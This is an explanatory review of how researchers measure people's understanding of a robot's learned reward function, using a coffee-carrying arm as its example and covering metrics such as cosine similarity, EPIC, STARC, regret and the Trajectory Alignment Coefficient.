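# Measuring how accurately people understand a robot's learned objective

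## What is a person's mental model of a robot's learned objective?

Some robots work towards a goal that an engineer wrote down in advance, while others estimate the goal from people who show the robot how to do a task, push its arm when it goes wrong, or pick the better of two motions. These people form beliefs about what the robot has learned, which researchers in human-robot interaction call mental models. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) defines a mental model as the person's estimate of what the robot has learned and their expectations of how it will behave once deployed. A mental model can be wrong, and since nobody can observe it directly, researchers have to infer it from what people say and do.

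### A mug, a table and a laptop

A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table. Its owner wants it to keep the mug low, so that a drop does little damage, and away from an open laptop. After some teaching, the arm keeps the mug low, but it has learned nothing about the laptop. When the laptop lies near the shortest route, the arm carries the coffee right past it.

Researchers use tasks very like this one in the laboratory. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a robot arm carrying a coffee mug as its running example. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), participants taught a real arm to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and from people.

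To choose between motions, the arm needs a reward function: a rule that gives each behaviour a number, which the robot tries to make as large as possible. The behaviour it scores is a trajectory, written ξ, meaning one complete course of action from picking the mug up to setting it down. The score depends on features, which are measurable properties of the trajectory, and on weights, which fix how much each feature counts. In the form that most of this research uses,

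R(ξ) = θ·φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) is the list of feature values and θ the list of weights. The dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose the two features are the mug's height and its closeness to the laptop, each scored from 0 to 1. The straight route scores 0.1 for height and 0.9 for closeness. A detour round the laptop scores 0.2 and 0.1, because the arm has to lift a little to swing clear. If the owner's weights are −0.6 for height and −0.8 for closeness, the straight route earns −0.78 and the detour −0.20, so the owner prefers the detour. The arm's own weights are −1 and 0, which give the straight route −0.1 and the detour −0.2, so it goes straight. Regret is the reward lost by following one behaviour instead of the best one. Under the owner's reward function, the arm's choice has a regret of 0.58.

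A policy is more general than a trajectory because it is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each situation, including table arrangements the owner has never set up. If the owner puts the laptop at the far end of the table, the same policy produces a harmless trajectory.

The linear form is a simplification that works only if the feature list includes everything that matters. Different weights can also produce identical behaviour, which makes it harder to score a person's beliefs about the weights.

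### How the arm gets its weights

The robot infers the weights of its reward function from human feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models most kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Someone who answers a comparison chooses between two trajectories. Someone who gives a demonstration chooses, implicitly, from every trajectory they could have shown. Someone who gives a correction chooses from all the pushes they could have given, each of which the robot translates into the trajectory that would result. The model assumes that people choose roughly in line with their reward function, so the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β·R), where a larger β describes a more reliable chooser. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to assign more probability to weights that make the observed choice likely. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine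 Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) builds on the same account.

Suppose the arm shows its owner both routes and the owner picks the detour. With β set to 5, a person with the owner's weights would pick it about 95% of the time, and a person who cared only about height would pick it about 38% of the time. This one answer therefore multiplies the odds of the weights that include the laptop, relative to the height-only weights, by about 2.5.

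Corrections can work faster, while the arm is still moving. Losey and colleagues derive a simple rule for them:

new θ = old θ + α·(φ(ξ_corrected) − φ(ξ_robot))

The robot compares the features of the trajectory the person seems to want with those of its own plan, and moves its weights in the direction of the difference, with step size α. If α is 0.5 and the owner pushes the arm from the straight route onto the detour, the laptop weight moves from 0 to −0.4, which is enough to make the robot choose the detour from then on. The push also happens to lift the mug, so the height weight moves from −1 to −0.95, a change the owner never meant to teach. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and reduce it by having the robot infer which single feature the person most likely meant to change and update only that weight.

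Merker and colleagues describe an ordinary way for an arm to end up with no laptop weight. A person who is concentrating on the mug lets the arm pass the laptop at varying distances. That variation looks the same whether the person does not care about the laptop or was not attending to it. In their model, each feature has its own β, and when a feature's β is near zero, any weight on that feature fits the demonstrations equally well.

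### Three sets of weights

Three different things in the example could loosely be called "the objective". The true objective, θ*, is what the owner wants. The learned objective, θ_R, is the robot's current estimate of it. The mental model, θ_H, is what the owner believes the robot has learned.

| | Weight on height | Weight on closeness to laptop |
|---|---|---|
| True objective, θ* | −0.6 | −0.8 |
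| Learned objective, θ_R | −1 | 0 |
| Mental model, θ_H | −0.6 | −0.8 |

This owner understands θ* but is wrong about θ_R. If the laptop sat at the far end of the table during the last few runs, an arm that avoids laptops would have taken the same path as one that ignores them. The owner, who knows that laptops matter, could easily have assumed that the arm was avoiding the laptop.

θ_H can also understate what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but is unsure how high to carry them. To find out, it shows a person two motions that differ sharply in height, one of which also fails to stack the dishes. This question is a good one for learning, but it leads the person to conclude that the robot is still confused about stacking.

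The experiment by Merker and colleagues shows that people who know θ* can still choose the wrong feature to teach. All 12 participants were told the four things the robot should care about, and the list was repeated before each condition. In one condition, the robot arm then made its best current attempt at the task, and participants gave demonstrations aimed at whatever it seemed not to understand. They frequently picked the wrong feature. The sample is small, and participants' own reports of what they had emphasised are only indirect evidence of what they believed about the robot. But because they had been told the goals, the most likely source of error is their judgment of what the robot had learned.

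θ_R need not be a single list of numbers. A robot that reasons in the Bayesian way holds a probability distribution over weights, and a person can be wrong about its spread as well as its centre. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey therefore summarise what the robot has learned in two parts, the features of the behaviour it would produce on average and how much those features vary across the weights it still considers possible. An owner might correctly believe that the arm leans towards avoiding the laptop, and miss that the belief rests on one ambiguous push.

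Earlier work also assumes that people have a θ_H. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) treats people as holding a belief about θ_R that shapes how they act. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) models the observer as learning much as the robot does, by starting from a prior over weights, watching trajectories, and favouring the weights under which those trajectories look best. That model assumes the observer already knows which features are relevant, which may not be true of real owners.

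### Other beliefs about the robot

Suppose the owner watches the arm carry coffee past the laptop and does nothing. They may have a mistaken θ_H, thinking that the arm has learned to keep clear of the laptop and that this run was a fluke. Or they may know what the arm has learned and hold back for another reason. They may believe that the gripper holds a mug too steadily to spill (a belief about how the world works), that the arm cannot bend round the laptop (a belief about what it can do), or that the one push they gave it earlier will take effect overnight (a belief about how it learns). Each belief needs a different remedy, so a researcher who sees only the missing correction cannot tell which one to fix.

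Researchers in this area have studied people's beliefs about the world the longest. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) argues that actions which look poor may be close to optimal given the person's mistaken beliefs about how actions affect the environment. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial and found that such misconceptions carry over into feedback given through comparisons, corrections and an off switch.

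Beliefs about how the robot learns are harder to separate from θ_H, because they produce it. An owner who overestimates what one push teaches the arm will then overestimate what the arm has learned. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) separates misunderstanding what the learner knows from misunderstanding how it learns. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (2026) adds that a teacher may expect learning to happen during the interaction when it happens afterwards, or the reverse. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) models two ways such mistakes can distort θ_H. The teacher may misjudge what the learner will infer from an example, or may misread the learner's replies by expecting them to be about the same thing as the lesson.

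People may even assume that a robot has beliefs about what others are thinking. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, showed 155 people a video in which a person secretly moved a ball while a robot was distracted. Of the viewers, 19% explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it, although robots arguably can't form such beliefs. An owner who makes the same assumption at the table might expect the arm to have noticed a wince.

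### Why a teacher needs θ_H to be right

A correction is useful when it addresses something the robot has not learned. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that height is the arm's weak point, and presses the mug down from 0.1 to 0.05 as it travels along the straight route. The laptop feature does not change, so the update rule leaves its weight at 0, and on the next run the coffee passes the laptop as before. The owner's correction was sincere and consistent with θ*, but it addressed something the arm had already learned. The table's other error is worse in one respect, because an owner who believes the arm already avoids the laptop has no reason to correct it at all.

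Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, write that to choose the actions that teach a robot most, a teacher must track the robot's beliefs about the reward as they change, which may take more memory and attention than people have.

A robot that chooses its own questions does not depend on θ_H, because it has direct access to its own uncertainty, but it may learn less from each question than it would from a comparison chosen by a teacher. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) measures the value of a comparison by how many of the robot's remaining candidate weights it rules out. A robot that does not know the answer in advance can, on average, rule out at most half of them with each question, a gain of one bit. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a pair that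 rules out three quarters, a gain of two bits. But the teacher must know which candidates remain to find that pair, so the advantage shrinks as θ_H falls out of date, a gap Mirenzi and Admoni call teacher-model drift.

An experiment by Callaghan and colleagues offers some support. Thirty people taught a sorting rule to a virtual learner by placing cards in bins. When the learner's replies addressed the false beliefs it estimated the teacher held about it, people then chose more informative cards. More accurate beliefs are the natural explanation, but the experiment varied only the replies and did not measure the teachers' beliefs directly. Sorting cards by one short rule is also much simpler than a robot's task at a kitchen table.

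Researchers use four kinds of test to find out what θ_H is. In a behaviour-prediction task, a person says or shows what the robot would do, for instance by tracing the mug's route with the laptop in a new position. In a direct probe, the person says which features count in the reward function and how heavily. In a freeze probe, researchers pause the task, hide the displays and question the person, who has to answer from what they had in mind at that moment. For self-reported understanding, people rate their own understanding, often by how much they agree with a statement such as "I could tell what the robot had learned". Such questionnaires are the standard approach, according to Habibian and colleagues' review.

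## What counts as the right answer when a belief about a reward is scored?

To score any of these tests, a researcher needs a ground truth to compare with what a person says or implies about the robot. The learned objective, θ_R, is a more natural choice than the true objective, θ*, because someone who correctly believes that the robot has learned the wrong thing deserves full marks. In many experiments the researcher can read the weights of θ_R directly. Comparing them with the weights a person gives can still produce a misleading score, because very different weights can describe the same robot, and someone whose weights are nearly right can still get its behaviour wrong.

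### Ana, Ben and the laptop

Suppose that after more lessons the arm scores each route on two features, both measured in metres. The route's distance from the laptop has a weight of 0.8, and its shortness, meaning how much shorter it is than the longest available route, has a weight of 0.6. Ana believes the weights are (0.6, 0.8). Ben believes they are (1, 0), which would mean that only distance from the laptop counts.

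Researchers often compare two lists of weights by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(θ_H, θ_R) = (θ_H · θ_R) / (‖θ_H‖ × ‖θ_R‖)

Here ‖θ‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. All three arrows in the example have length 1, so Ana's cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and Ben's is 0.8.

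Ana and Ben are then asked which of two routes the arm would take. The detour stays a metre from the laptop and saves nothing, so its features are (1, 0). The shortcut's features are (0, 1). The arm's weights give the detour a score of 0.8 and the shortcut 0.6, so the arm takes the detour. Ana's weights give the detour 0.6 and the shortcut 0.8, so she predicts the shortcut. Ben correctly predicts the detour, although his cosine is lower than Ana's.

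Ana's 0.96 is related to how often she would predict wrongly. If the differences between pairs of routes pointed in every direction equally often, a person's chance of a wrong prediction would be the angle between the two arrows divided by 180 degrees, which is 9% for Ana and 20% for Ben. In a kitchen, though, some kinds of pairs are more common than others. Getting further from the laptop usually means taking a longer path, and Ana's mistake is about that trade-off.

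### Different numbers, same robot

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change what the arm does, so someone who answers (8, 6) has described the arm perfectly and gets a cosine similarity of 1.

The choice of units can also change Ben's cosine, even though his belief and the arm stay the same. If the researcher records shortness in centimetres, each value becomes 100 times larger and the matching weight 100 times smaller, and Ben's cosine rises above 0.999. If she records laptop distance in centimetres instead, the cosine falls to about 0.01.

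When two features always change together, different weights on them can give the same scores. Suppose the laptop's charger always sits right beside it, and the arm has one feature for distance from the laptop and another for distance from the charger. Weights of (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.4) on these two features give every route the same score. A person who thinks the arm avoids the charger will predict every run correctly unless the charger is moved, but will get a cosine of 0 if the robot's stored weights happen to put all the weight on the laptop.

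Engineers also change rewards on purpose without meaning to change the goal. To speed up learning they may add potential-based shaping, a bonus for progress:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this formula, s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later reward count for less. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, such as one that rises as the mug nears the far side of the table. Over a long run, each step adds a discounted Φ(s′) that the next step subtracts, so the bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every route from the same start loses this same amount, so the routes' ranking doesn't change. A person can therefore read the shaped reward correctly and still be wrong to conclude that the arm's goal includes staying near the far side.

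Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by positive scaling and potential-based shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add a change that preserves optimal policies only when outcomes have particular probabilities. Suppose a mug, once set down, slides left or right with equal chance. A reward of 1 for either outcome then has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for left and 0 for right. If the table is tilted so that the mug always slides right, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives 0. A belief can therefore be equivalent to θ_R in the kitchen where it was tested and wrong in another kitchen.

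### Four candidates for the ground truth

The right answer could be the weights, which have the problems just described, or the ranking of trajectories that θ_R produces. Rescaling and changes of unit don't alter the ranking, and neither does shaping if all the trajectories start in the same place. A ranking also includes the robot's second and third choices. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B to C, and a robot that has learned to prefer A to C to B. The robot correctly goes to A when it can, but if A is out of reach it goes to C, the user's least favourite. Similarly, a person who mixed up a robot's second and third choices would still predict its behaviour correctly whenever its first choice was available.

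More beliefs count as correct if the right answer is the optimal policy, the best action in every situation according to θ_R. For example, suppose there is also a middle route with features (0.8, 0.8), which the arm scores at 1.12 and ranks above both the detour and the shortcut. A person with positive weights (a, b) will also rank it first if a/4 < b < 4a. Ana's belief is within that range, as are many others, but Ben's is not.

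Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use sets of weights like this one to build short tests for robots, in which a few well-chosen comparisons establish whether a robot's reward leads to behaviour that is optimal for a human. The same construction could test a person's belief about a robot. Every policy is optimal under a reward that is zero everywhere, so a person who says "nothing matters to it" gives an answer consistent with everything the arm does. Brown and colleagues rule out this answer by requiring that every policy that is optimal under the candidate reward also be optimal under the reference reward.

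The last candidate is the policy that the robot actually runs. Real planners search only some of the possible routes. If the arm's planner never considers the middle route, the arm takes the detour. Ana correctly works out which route the reward favours but mispredicts what the arm does. Ben predicts the detour and is marked correct, though his reason has nothing to do with the planner. Gleave and colleagues point out the same problem for engineers, who cannot tell from a trained robot's bad behaviour alone whether the reward is wrong or the optimisation failed. Sanneman and Shah warn that planning can also fail in people, who may understand every weight in the reward and still be unable to turn the weights into a plan.

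The choice should depend on what the belief is for. An owner deciding whether to leave the laptop out needs to know what the arm will do, including when it plans badly. A teacher needs to know the reward, because a correction changes the reward's weights but not the planner. Teaching the arm that short paths matter won't help it find a route that its planner never searches. For teaching, the ranking of policies is a better ground truth than the optimal policy alone. The order of the other policies also matters because algorithms often miss the best one, as Skalse and colleagues point out when discussing the uses of learned rewards.

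### Regret and distances between rewards

Regret turns a belief into a cost. Take the trajectory that is best under the person's belief, ξ_H, and the one that is best under the robot's reward, ξ_R, and score both with the robot's weights:

regret = θ_R·φ(ξ_R) − θ_R·φ(ξ_H)

If the detour and the shortcut are the only routes, Ana's regret is 0.2 and Ben's is 0. Adding the middle route reverses their order, with Ana's regret falling to 0 and Ben's rising to 0.32.

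Gleave and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on such a short menu, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts both rewards into a standard form in which any potential-based shaping cancels out. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a broad sample of transitions (single steps from one state to the next) and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

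The correlation step is useful by itself for whole routes that share a starting point, because shaping only shifts all their scores by a constant. It also handles differences in units and correlated features, because it compares the routes' scores rather than the weights. Suppose that across the kitchen's routes the two features are equally spread out and have a correlation of −0.9, because staying clear of the laptop nearly always lengthens the path. Ana's scores for the routes then correlate with the arm's at 0.44, and Ben's at 0.71. Ben understands the arm better in this kitchen, even though Ana's cosine was higher (0.96, against 0.8 for Ben).

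Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, but the limit is loose. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is at least 320 times the product of the distance and the size of the reward, so it guarantees little unless the distance is tiny. EPIC also samples transitions that may be impossible in practice. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC therefore judges a learned reward on inputs unlike its training data, where the reward's values can be inaccurate.

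Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the environment's dynamics into account. Their method removes differences caused by shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward. It then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order, and it gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all pairs of rewards lie close to 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, so a person whose belief is 0.5 away from the robot's reward has probably understood nothing. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

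The distance is harder to estimate outside small environments. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself in a simulated arm with continuous movement. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, on a scale where the opposite reward came out at 1.7. The estimates still ranked the rewards they tried correctly. A researcher could reasonably use such a figure to say that Ben is closer than Ana, but not how close he is.

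To score a person's belief with either distance, a researcher also needs to express that belief as a complete reward function. This is possible if the person gives a weight for each feature on an agreed list, but not if they only say something like "It seems nervous around electronics."

### The Delft critique

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, examined how researchers judge whether a robot has learned a user's reward. They sorted most of the measures in use into two families and argued that both can mislead. One family compares weights, usually by cosine, and the other compares the reward that the resulting behaviour earns.

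Their simplest example is a vehicle that drives smooth curves and has two features, path length and jerkiness. The user weighs them equally, at (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the user's weights. On the way to one goal, (0.4, 0.6) earns a reward of −5.92 and (0.6, 0.4) earns −6.36, while the best possible is −5.84. With the goal elsewhere, (0.4, 0.6) earns −3.56 and (0.6, 0.4) earns −3.39, which is the best possible. Cosine similarity therefore doesn't distinguish between the estimates even though their rewards differ, and the estimate that earns more on one goal earns less on the other.

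Both failures occur because a change in the weights may leave the planner's route unchanged or move it to the other side of an obstacle. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the reward lost can be arbitrarily large at any cosine below 1. This worst case requires features that can grow without limit, which a kitchen table does not have. Their simulations are more relevant to ordinary use. In each of three tasks, the average correlation between cosine and reward was between 0.41 and 0.45 across 1,000 combinations of user and planning problem, with individual cases ranging from −0.39 to 0.96. The correlation between reward in one setting and reward in another was 0.44 for the curve-driving vehicle, 0.48 for a simulated car and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks.

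Wilde and Alonso-Mora's formulas score a robot's estimate of a user's weights. The same formulas can score a person's belief about a robot's weights if the robot's weights replace the user's and the person's belief replaces the robot's estimate. The proofs still hold, but the correlations may not, because Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew their weights at random, and someone who has watched a robot for twenty minutes does not hold a random belief. Their suggested remedy, testing in several settings, applies equally to people.

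### Scoring a ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient avoids the weights altogether. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, devised it to check whether an engineer's reward function agrees with the preferences of someone who knows the task. That person ranks a set of trajectories, the reward function gives its own ranking, and the coefficient compares them pair by pair:

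coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ and Y₀ count pairs that are tied in only one ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

In their example, a reward function gives a safe drive 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected reward of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but a sensible person would rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

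Muslimani and colleagues note that the formula can also compare two reward functions. It can be extended to score a person's mental model by asking them to rank trajectories as they think the robot would, then comparing that ranking with the one under θ_R. The person doesn't need a vocabulary of features. On a four-by-four grid, coefficients from 12 trajectories agreed closely with coefficients from 1,200, so the task need not be long, although a real kitchen may need more variety. One drawback is that every swapped pair lowers the score by the same amount, whether the person mixes up two nearly equal routes or ranks a crash above a parked car.

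| Measure | Ana (0.6, 0.8) | Ben (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Choice between detour and shortcut | Wrong | Right |
| Regret, detour and shortcut only | 0.20 | 0 |
| Regret, middle route added | 0 | 0.32 |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, three routes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correlation of scores, kitchen with trade-offs | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The user study that accompanied the coefficient also shows that even experts can learn little from a list of weights. Eleven people trained in reinforcement learning saw pairs of reward functions, along with an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and had to pick the function that better matched the expert's preferences. With only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward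 function and guess what will happen". When they also had the coefficient, participants were right 93% of the time.

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had another 11 practitioners tune the eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. The standard values of these weights are on very different scales. Agents trained on the resulting rewards hit the landing pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. Both studies are small, but their participants had far more training than most people who will teach a robot.

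### When the robot holds a distribution

Suppose now that the arm gives a probability of 60% to the weights (0.8, 0.6) and 40% to (0.6, 0.8). The average is (0.72, 0.68), and an arm that plans with the average always takes the detour over the shortcut. Someone could correctly predict the detour while falsely believing that the arm is certain the laptop matters more. A test that records only the predicted route cannot distinguish this person from someone who knows the arm is uncertain. It would be better to ask what probability the arm gives to the detour being the preferred route, and score the answer against 60%.

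Brown and colleagues handle uncertainty differently when a test has to rely on estimated weights. They use the average weights to estimate the difference in value between two trajectories, and keep only the questions where that difference exceeds a threshold. The detour and the shortcut differ by 0.04, so a threshold of 0.1 would remove that question. This makes marking fairer because nobody loses a point over a near tie. But it also removes the questions where the robot's preference is least certain, which are the ones where a teacher most needs to know its preference.

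### When the reward has no named features

When a neural network computes a reward directly from camera images, there is no list of features to ask about. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained such a network on pictures of a small grid, where an agent earned 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. By editing the pictures, they found that the network had instead learned to output a value close to 1 whenever no goal block was visible. Because the agent hides the block by standing on it, this gave nearly the right answer every time.

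In a second grid with two goal blocks, the network's outputs were very inaccurate, yet agents trained on them did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The description "It wants to reach the goal" is right about the policy in both grids but wrong about the learned reward, so whether it counts as correct depends on which of the two is being scored. Michaud and colleagues describe a grid where this difference would matter because it contains an object that makes all the goal blocks vanish. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object.

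The network still gives a number to any trajectory, so a researcher can use it to rank trajectories and score a person's ranking against that one. The set of trajectories has to include some odd cases, such as the vanishing goals, or the two descriptions will get the same score. Heat maps that show which pixels affect the output are a weaker ground truth. Michaud and colleagues found that they were good at revealing what the network responds to but couldn't show whether a change in its output would alter behaviour.

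### When there is no reward at all

Many recent robots run vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and directly produce movements. They learn largely by imitating demonstrations and contain no reward function to inspect. Constructing one afterwards doesn't establish a single right answer, because many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including the one that is zero everywhere.

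It is unsafe to treat the instruction as the robot's objective, because a robot asked for the soup can may not have learned to pursue what it is asked for. Several 2026 studies show why. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained without any instructions that succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 tabletop tasks, against 47.8% for a version that received them. The scenes alone therefore supplied most of what the model needed, though this doesn't show that the instructed version ignored its instructions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) calls such cues visual shortcuts, and notes that when the usual link between scene and task breaks, a policy that relies on them does what the scene suggests instead of what the person asked.

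*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six models more directly, by recording where each first closed its gripper. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, two models went to the original task's location in every episode, and a third did so in 167 of 200. The other three, all from the π family, went to where the newly named object had stood during training in 157 to 197 of 200 episodes. To an owner, these three would seem to be following instructions. But when the researchers swapped the positions of the named object and another object, only π0.5 ever reached for the named object in its new position. The other five models closed the gripper at the old position in 796 of 800 episodes.

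For such a robot, "the learned objective" can only mean a description of what it pursues that stays accurate when the scene and the instruction change. "It fetches what I name" fails this test, and "it reaches for where that object used to be" does much better. A success rate can't replace such a description. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) observes that it can be read as the probability that a task succeeds, which doesn't show what the robot was doing when it failed. The method in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) gives a more useful ground truth by holding the scene fixed, varying the instruction and mapping where the gripper goes over 50 trials. A researcher can then ask people to mark where they expect the gripper to go.

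Even then, the right answer may be a proportion. After the swap, π0.5 went to the old location in 121 of 200 episodes, to the object in 42 and somewhere else in 37. Someone who says it usually goes to the old location but sometimes finds the object understands it well, but a test that accepts only one location would mark half of that answer wrong.

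## Can people predict what the robot will do?

People can often predict what a robot will do, but their success depends heavily on which situations the researcher asks about. In one experiment, among people who had received no explanation of a game-playing agent, at least three quarters correctly predicted four of its decisions, but at most a quarter correctly predicted two others. An overall percentage of correct predictions therefore means little unless the reader knows which situations were tested.

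Behaviour-prediction tasks need no shared vocabulary. The owner of the coffee-carrying arm only has to say where the mug will go, without naming a feature or estimating a weight. A researcher can show the owner several routes and ask which one the arm would take, stop the arm partway and ask what it will do next, or ask the owner to draw the whole route on a map of the table.

Picking a route is easiest for the owner, but it is too easy if the wrong routes are obviously bad. Asking for the next move produces many answers quickly, though a single move may reveal little about a trade-off that spans a whole trip. Drawing a route leaves less room for a lucky guess because there are so many possible routes. It also requires the owner to plan as the robot would.

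### Scoring a choice and scoring a path

Sanneman and Shah define one score for picking and another for drawing. In preference elicitation, the person says which behaviour the robot's reward function favours, and the score is the share of correct choices. In best demonstration, the person produces the path they think is best under the robot's reward function, and the score is one minus the normalized regret:

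score = 1 − (R(ξ_R) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ_R)

Here R is the robot's reward function, ξ_R is the best path under it, and ξ_H is the person's path. If the best path earns 10 and the person's path earns 8, the regret is 2 and the score is 0.8. Scoring people by their share of correct choices would give no credit for this near miss.

The formula scores wrong predictions above perfect ones when the best available reward is negative. This is common because engineers often subtract a little reward for every step to discourage long paths. Suppose each step subtracts 1, the best path takes 2 steps and the person's path takes 4. The rewards are −2 and −4, so the regret is again 2. Dividing it by −2 gives −1, and the score is 1 − (−1) = 2, twice the score of a perfect prediction. A longer path would score even higher. The same happens with the arm that had learned nothing about the laptop. Its straight route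 had a reward of −0.1 and the detour −0.2, so an owner who wrongly predicted the detour would also score 2.

One repair is to place the person's path on a scale that runs from the worst reward to the best:

score = (R(ξ_H) − R_worst) / (R(ξ_R) − R_worst)

If the worst path earns −10, the four-step path scores 6/8, or 0.75. Scaling the score also fixes a less obvious fault. Giving the robot a bonus of 100 for every delivery would not change its choices between delivery routes, but it would change the four-step path's original score from 2 to 0.98, while the scaled score would stay at 0.75.

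The scaled score's weakness is that it depends on which path counts as the worst. A robot on a grid can walk in circles, and if the researcher allows a path that earns −42, the four-step answer's score rises to 0.95. Researchers therefore need to fix the set of allowed paths before the test and report what it contains.

Sanneman and Shah introduced their scores in a proposal for an experiment. A later article, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared a broad range of explanation techniques in scenarios of varying complexity.

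### Recognising a car's driving style

The driving study in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, by Sandy Huang and colleagues, is an early example of the picking task. Participants watched a simulated self-driving car whose reward function weighed its closeness to another car, its acceleration, its change from its starting speed, how much it turned and how far it was from its goal. Then, in each of six new traffic situations, they picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's style. The wrong options all scored clearly worse under the car's reward function. Huang and colleagues decided against having participants drive as the car would, because people can't easily drive like someone else.

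The experiment compared several ways of choosing the examples that participants watched, each based on a different model of how people infer a reward from behaviour. A viewer using exact inference rejects every set of reward weights for which the observed trajectory is not the best one. An ideal exact-inference viewer needed only one example, because in a well-chosen situation every wrong set of weights would produce a slightly different path. Huang and colleagues also tried five versions of approximate inference, in which the viewer tolerates small differences. In some versions, the viewer tolerates trajectories with similar rewards, and in others, trajectories that look alike or use the same general manoeuvre.

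The study recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who could say afterwards what the car's two possible goals were. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the rating counted as positive for a right choice and negative for a wrong one. Under the best approximate model, people reject weights only if those weights would have put the car somewhere visibly different. People who saw the examples chosen under this model scored higher than people who saw the single example chosen under exact inference (p = 0.025; chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40).

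That result is weaker than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues singled out this model for doing best of the five, and most of the others did little better than exact inference. It also did not clearly beat eight examples taken from random traffic situations (p = 0.23). The score is hard to interpret too, because people who are guessing can raise it just by reporting less confidence. Someone who guesses among four options averages −2 if they always report a confidence of 4, and −0.5 if they always report 1.

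When another car occupied the lane it wanted, the simulated car could speed up and merge in front or slow down and merge behind, depending on the gap. People who had seen only one of these manoeuvres were worse at predicting the other than people who had seen neither. They apparently concluded that the car always made the manoeuvre they had seen, and kept expecting it when the gap changed. Huang and colleagues counted an example as helpful if it showed the manoeuvre that the question called for, and subtracted examples from the total if people had seen only the opposite one. The correlation with the confidence score was 0.83 for this count and 0.03 for the plain number of examples. When examples were added until every manoeuvre had appeared at least once, the best model did better than random examples, though only just (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

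### Predicting the next move in a game

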